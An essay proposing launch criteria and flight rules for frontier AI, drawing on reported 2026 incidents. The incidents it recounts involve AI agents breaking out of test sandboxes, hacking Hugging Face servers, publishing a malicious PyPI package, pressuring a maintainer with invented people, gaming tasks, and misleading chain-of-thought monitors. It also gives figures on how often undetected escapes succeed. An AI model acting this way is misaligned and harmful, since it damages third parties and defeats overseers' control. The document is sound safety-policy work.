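The risk assessments in Amodei's proposed law would work as launch criteria only if somebody decided beforehand which results meant "no-go". How strict the criteria should be depends on how easily the AI developer can stop or undo the launch.

### Four kinds of launch

| Launch | Hold | Scrub | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
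| Large training run | Pause and save the model's current state | Abandon the run | Mostly, apart from any harm the model does during training |
| First internal use | Keep the model in a closed test environment | Keep using the previous model | Partly: staff can switch it off, but may not find every change it made |
| Public release | Delay, or admit only a few customers | Keep selling the previous model | Partly: the company can withdraw the model, but not what customers did with it |
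| Release of weights | Keep the files private | Offer the model only through the company's own servers | No |

Training is the closest of these to a countdown, because a developer can stop it and return to an earlier point. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a longer hold in April, when the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs.

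Developers may also need to stop a training run quickly. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Internal use is harder to judge in advance. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that developers should rely less on testing before deployment and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This resembles Apollo, where controllers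 needed a new "go" before each risky phase.

Releasing a model's weights, like lighting the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, can't be undone. Once outsiders have copies, the developer can't recall them, and people with enough skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Releasing weights therefore needs the strictest launch criteria.

These four launches do not include the start of a safety test, which is also a launch because developers often switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. Models broke into real systems during safety tests in 2026.

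### How models under test reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. They had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. They found flaws in Artifactory, used it to reach the internet and searched Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, for answers to their test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

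OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, security staff traced an alert to agents doing the same thing during the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Heavy agent activity took Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

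OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage did not know how important the message board was. Similarly, the NASA managers who approved the Challenger launch did not know about the constraint on the booster seals.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it eventually found four incidents. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Claude with internet access, although Claude had been told it had none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most Python users install software from. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to break into a security company's systems.

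The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a third case on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

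A script that tries to open outside addresses from inside the sandbox is the simplest check on isolation. It would have given a different result in each case:

| Case | How the models reached the internet | Result of a connection test before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A misconfiguration left access open | Would have caught the fault |
| OpenAI | Agents exploited flaws in an internal service | Would probably have missed the flaws |
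| UK AISI | Staff allowed access so that agents could download tools | Would not have applied |

A harder check might have helped OpenAI. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI's agents found a new route through the rebuilt Artifactory in about a day, so such a rehearsal could well have exposed it before the tests resumed.

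AISI needed a different safeguard because it had opened the connection on purpose. It had no monitor designed to watch the exercise live, and the unsanctioned actions took place over several days. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is adding live monitoring.

Developers should also check that the model can solve each task in the intended way. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of AISI's prompts had also misled the agent into thinking it had to go beyond the task's limits. These faults don't excuse the models' behavior, but they take little effort to fix.

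### Six sample rules

**The rules below are invented illustrations in the Apollo four-column format.** Some borrow from measures that companies adopted after the incidents.

| Condition or malfunction | Phase | Ruling | Cues, notes and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment can reach the internet or any system outside the approved list | Before each test with safeguards off | No-go | Mandatory check: a connection test and a supervised escape attempt. Any exception names the permitted sites and requires a live monitor |
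| | During the test | Cut the connection, end the run and keep the logs | Act first, find the cause later |
| Loss of a required monitor | Before any run | Hold | "Loss" includes missing a fault that staff planted to test it |
| | Training or testing | Pause the model within one minute | Resume from the last monitored point |
| | Internal work on live systems | Finish or undo the current step, then pause | Stopping halfway could do damage |
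| | Public service | Move customers to an older model with a working monitor | |
| Alert that a model has crossed a security boundary | Training, testing or internal use | Pause all runs of that model unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Someone outside the team approves the restart after reading all earlier alerts |
| Tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability | Before internal use or public release | Treat the model as having the ability; hold until the matching safeguards work | Missing results count against the model |
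| Fewer than 3,000 clean alignment tests that the model did not recognise as tests | Before wide internal use or public release | No-go; limited, monitored use may continue | Exclude every run with signs of recognition |
| Any condition above unresolved, or unacceptable danger with safeguards removed | Before release of weights | Scrub | No waivers |

As in Apollo's telemetry rule, the response to losing a monitor depends on the phase. Pausing a training run delays it, but pausing an agent halfway through a change to a live database could break the database.

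### What today's measurements could support

Developers could adopt the isolation rule now. A connection test gives a clear answer, though a failed escape attempt is weaker evidence. If a model would escape in a fraction p of runs, the probability that it never escapes in n supervised attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true escape rate is 3 percent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is about 5 percent. A developer that sees 100 failed attempts therefore can't confidently exclude a 3 percent rate, which would mean about 30 escapes in a test of 1,000 runs. For a rate of one in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 attempts to bring the chance that all of them fail down to 5 percent. These figures assume the runs are independent, but OpenAI's agents told each other about the routes they had found.

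The developer would also have to repeat the check after every change to the environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack its new containment before resuming frontier training. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. These findings support the rule because they came from a deliberate search for weaknesses.

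Today's tools can support only half of the monitor rule. Software can easily detect that a monitor has stopped, but a running monitor may still miss an incident. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes as it works), and they missed the Mythos 5 incident. According to Anthropic, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated. A required monitor should therefore also check actions and network traffic, which are harder for the model to explain away.

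Developers lack reliable estimates of how often their monitors miss what they are meant to catch. UK AISI estimated this rate for a cheating monitor by testing it on examples that people had already identified. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends standard tests of how well people can follow a model's reasoning, with published results. With such figures, developers could set a minimum score for each monitor and hold the launch if a monitor fell below it.

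OpenAI already has something close to the alert rule. If its staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, an alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the hacking tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service and took full control of one of OpenAI's servers. A pause by about 12:35 would have come before both.

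OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch what its models did. Both companies knew about these incidents when they made these claims. Better evidence would come from drills in which a separate team invents attacks that the people who built the monitors haven't seen.

Developers could apply the rule on dangerous abilities today, as OpenAI did in August when it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra. It is much easier to show through testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, so as models improve, this rule would probably lead to a hold nearly every time. Safeguards would then become the main issue, and developers would need evidence that skilled outsiders had tried hard to break them and failed.

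The rule on recognised tests requires more than developers can reliably measure. If a model recognises 90 percent of its tests, a developer needs 30,000 runs to collect 3,000 in which the test went unrecognised. That many runs is feasible, but nobody can be sure which ones to exclude, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Researchers would need a way to detect recognition from the model's internal workings, and would have to show that it works on models trained to hide that recognition.

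Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards and measure what the copy can do, but it can't measure what other people will build from the model over the following years. The best available evidence would be a comparison with models whose weights are already public, since a model that is only slightly more capable than those probably adds little danger.

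### What AI developers could gain

The strongest argument for written rules is that they establish in advance who has the authority to act. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the people on call at OpenAI had to decide for themselves whether agents using an internal service as a message board justified stopping a test. With a written rule, they would have had both the answer and the authority to act. OpenAI is now specifying who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart in a misalignment incident.

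Rehearsals could show whether a stop order works. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still receiving a little traffic. A practice shutdown might have revealed that nobody had a complete list of running copies.

Fixed criteria also leave less to argue about under a deadline. A busy team has a reason to prefer the harmless explanation for a warning, as launch teams did at NASA. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

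Outsiders could also check logs to see whether a connection test ran before each evaluation, which is much easier than judging a claim that catastrophic risk is low. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of its incidents. If companies also logged each hold, waiver and missed check, investigators could look for patterns before an accident happens.

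OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a complete, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

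Developers need both a safety case, which explains why a run should be safe, and launch criteria, which specify what would stop it. The Shuttle's launch book similarly prints the reasoning for each limit beneath it. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that much of the danger appears only once a model is in use, which favours flight rules over launch criteria. Developers can use flight rules and launch criteria together, as NASA did.

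### Objections and replies

**AI has no well-understood physical limits.** Engineers could calculate how much nitrogen the Shuttle's aft compartment needed, but nobody has an equation linking a test score to a catastrophe. The objection is weaker for rules about the equipment around a model, such as whether a sandbox is connected or a monitor is running. NASA also set some limits without knowing exactly where danger began, such as the minimum temperature for fuelling. It could err on the side of caution because warmer temperatures clearly meant less risk from ice. With AI, a lower test score may not mean less danger, so the objection is still serious for rules about ability and alignment.

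Models can recognise tests, which weakens any criterion based on how a model behaves when tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage when four frontier models worked as coding assistants on safety research in a simulated AI lab. This is reassuring only to the extent that the models would have behaved the same way in a real lab.

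The 2026 incidents add the opposite problem, a model that treats the real world as a test. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models always stated first that the setting was simulated, which was true, so nobody knows how they would act in a real one. The best response is to rely as much as possible on criteria, such as the isolation check, that don't depend on whether the model treats its setting as real or simulated.

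**Models are becoming harder to monitor.** In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might weaken. By December, AISI had test results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

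凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. It also describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of all runs, so about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

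OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what they write.

A criterion can't stop this decline, but it can prevent people from getting used to it. Without a minimum, a company could accept a slightly less monitorable model each time, much as NASA accepted eroded O-rings. OpenAI has proposed making monitorability the first safety check that developers share, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), though it has not set a threshold. If every more capable model fell below the minimum, developers would have to invent better monitors, stop building more capable models, or lower the minimum, and lowering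 it would be the easiest.

**There are few past failures to learn from.** Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. So few severe incidents provide little data for setting limits, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Apollo's controllers also had little data, because the program had few flights, and they made up for this with simulations.

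AI developers can go further than NASA in checking whether a safe outcome was lucky, because they can restart a model from a chosen moment and see what else it might have done. NASA could not rerun an earlier safe Challenger flight in this way. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. This looked like a success, but when researchers replayed the episode, the model continued the attack in most of the other runs.

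**Rivals may not hold their releases.** OpenAI argues that a company that slows down alone can lose ground. This matters most for demanding criteria, such as those that could hold a release for months. A connection test uses very few resources, so competition is a poor excuse for skipping it. Monitoring uses more. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts OpenAI's computing overhead for monitoring at about 20 percent. But the breach led OpenAI to delay its frontier training runs, so a company that skips safeguards to save time may lose more time later.

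Companies could therefore adopt the rules on isolation, monitors and alerts on their own. Long holds on release probably need an agreement or law that also binds competitors, which the pacing proposals of November 2026 were meant to provide.

**Frontier AI has no independent range safety officer.** At Cape Canaveral, the people who can destroy a rocket don't report to the launch director. AI companies mostly supervise their own tests, and METR and AISI can report a danger but have no comparable power to stop a run. Governments can sometimes take a model off the market, but that would not have stopped the incidents of 2026, which happened before release or in special testing conditions.

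Some parts of a launch commit system for frontier AI are under discussion. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before deployment and to support independent assessments.

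An independent body can also make mistakes, as AISI did when it ran its exercise without a live monitor. But range safety has a narrower job than judging whether a mission is wise, and an AI version could start with a similarly narrow one. Outside officers would watch the network traffic from high-risk tests and be able to cut the connection. They would only have to decide whether the model had reached somewhere it was not supposed to be, not whether it was aligned.
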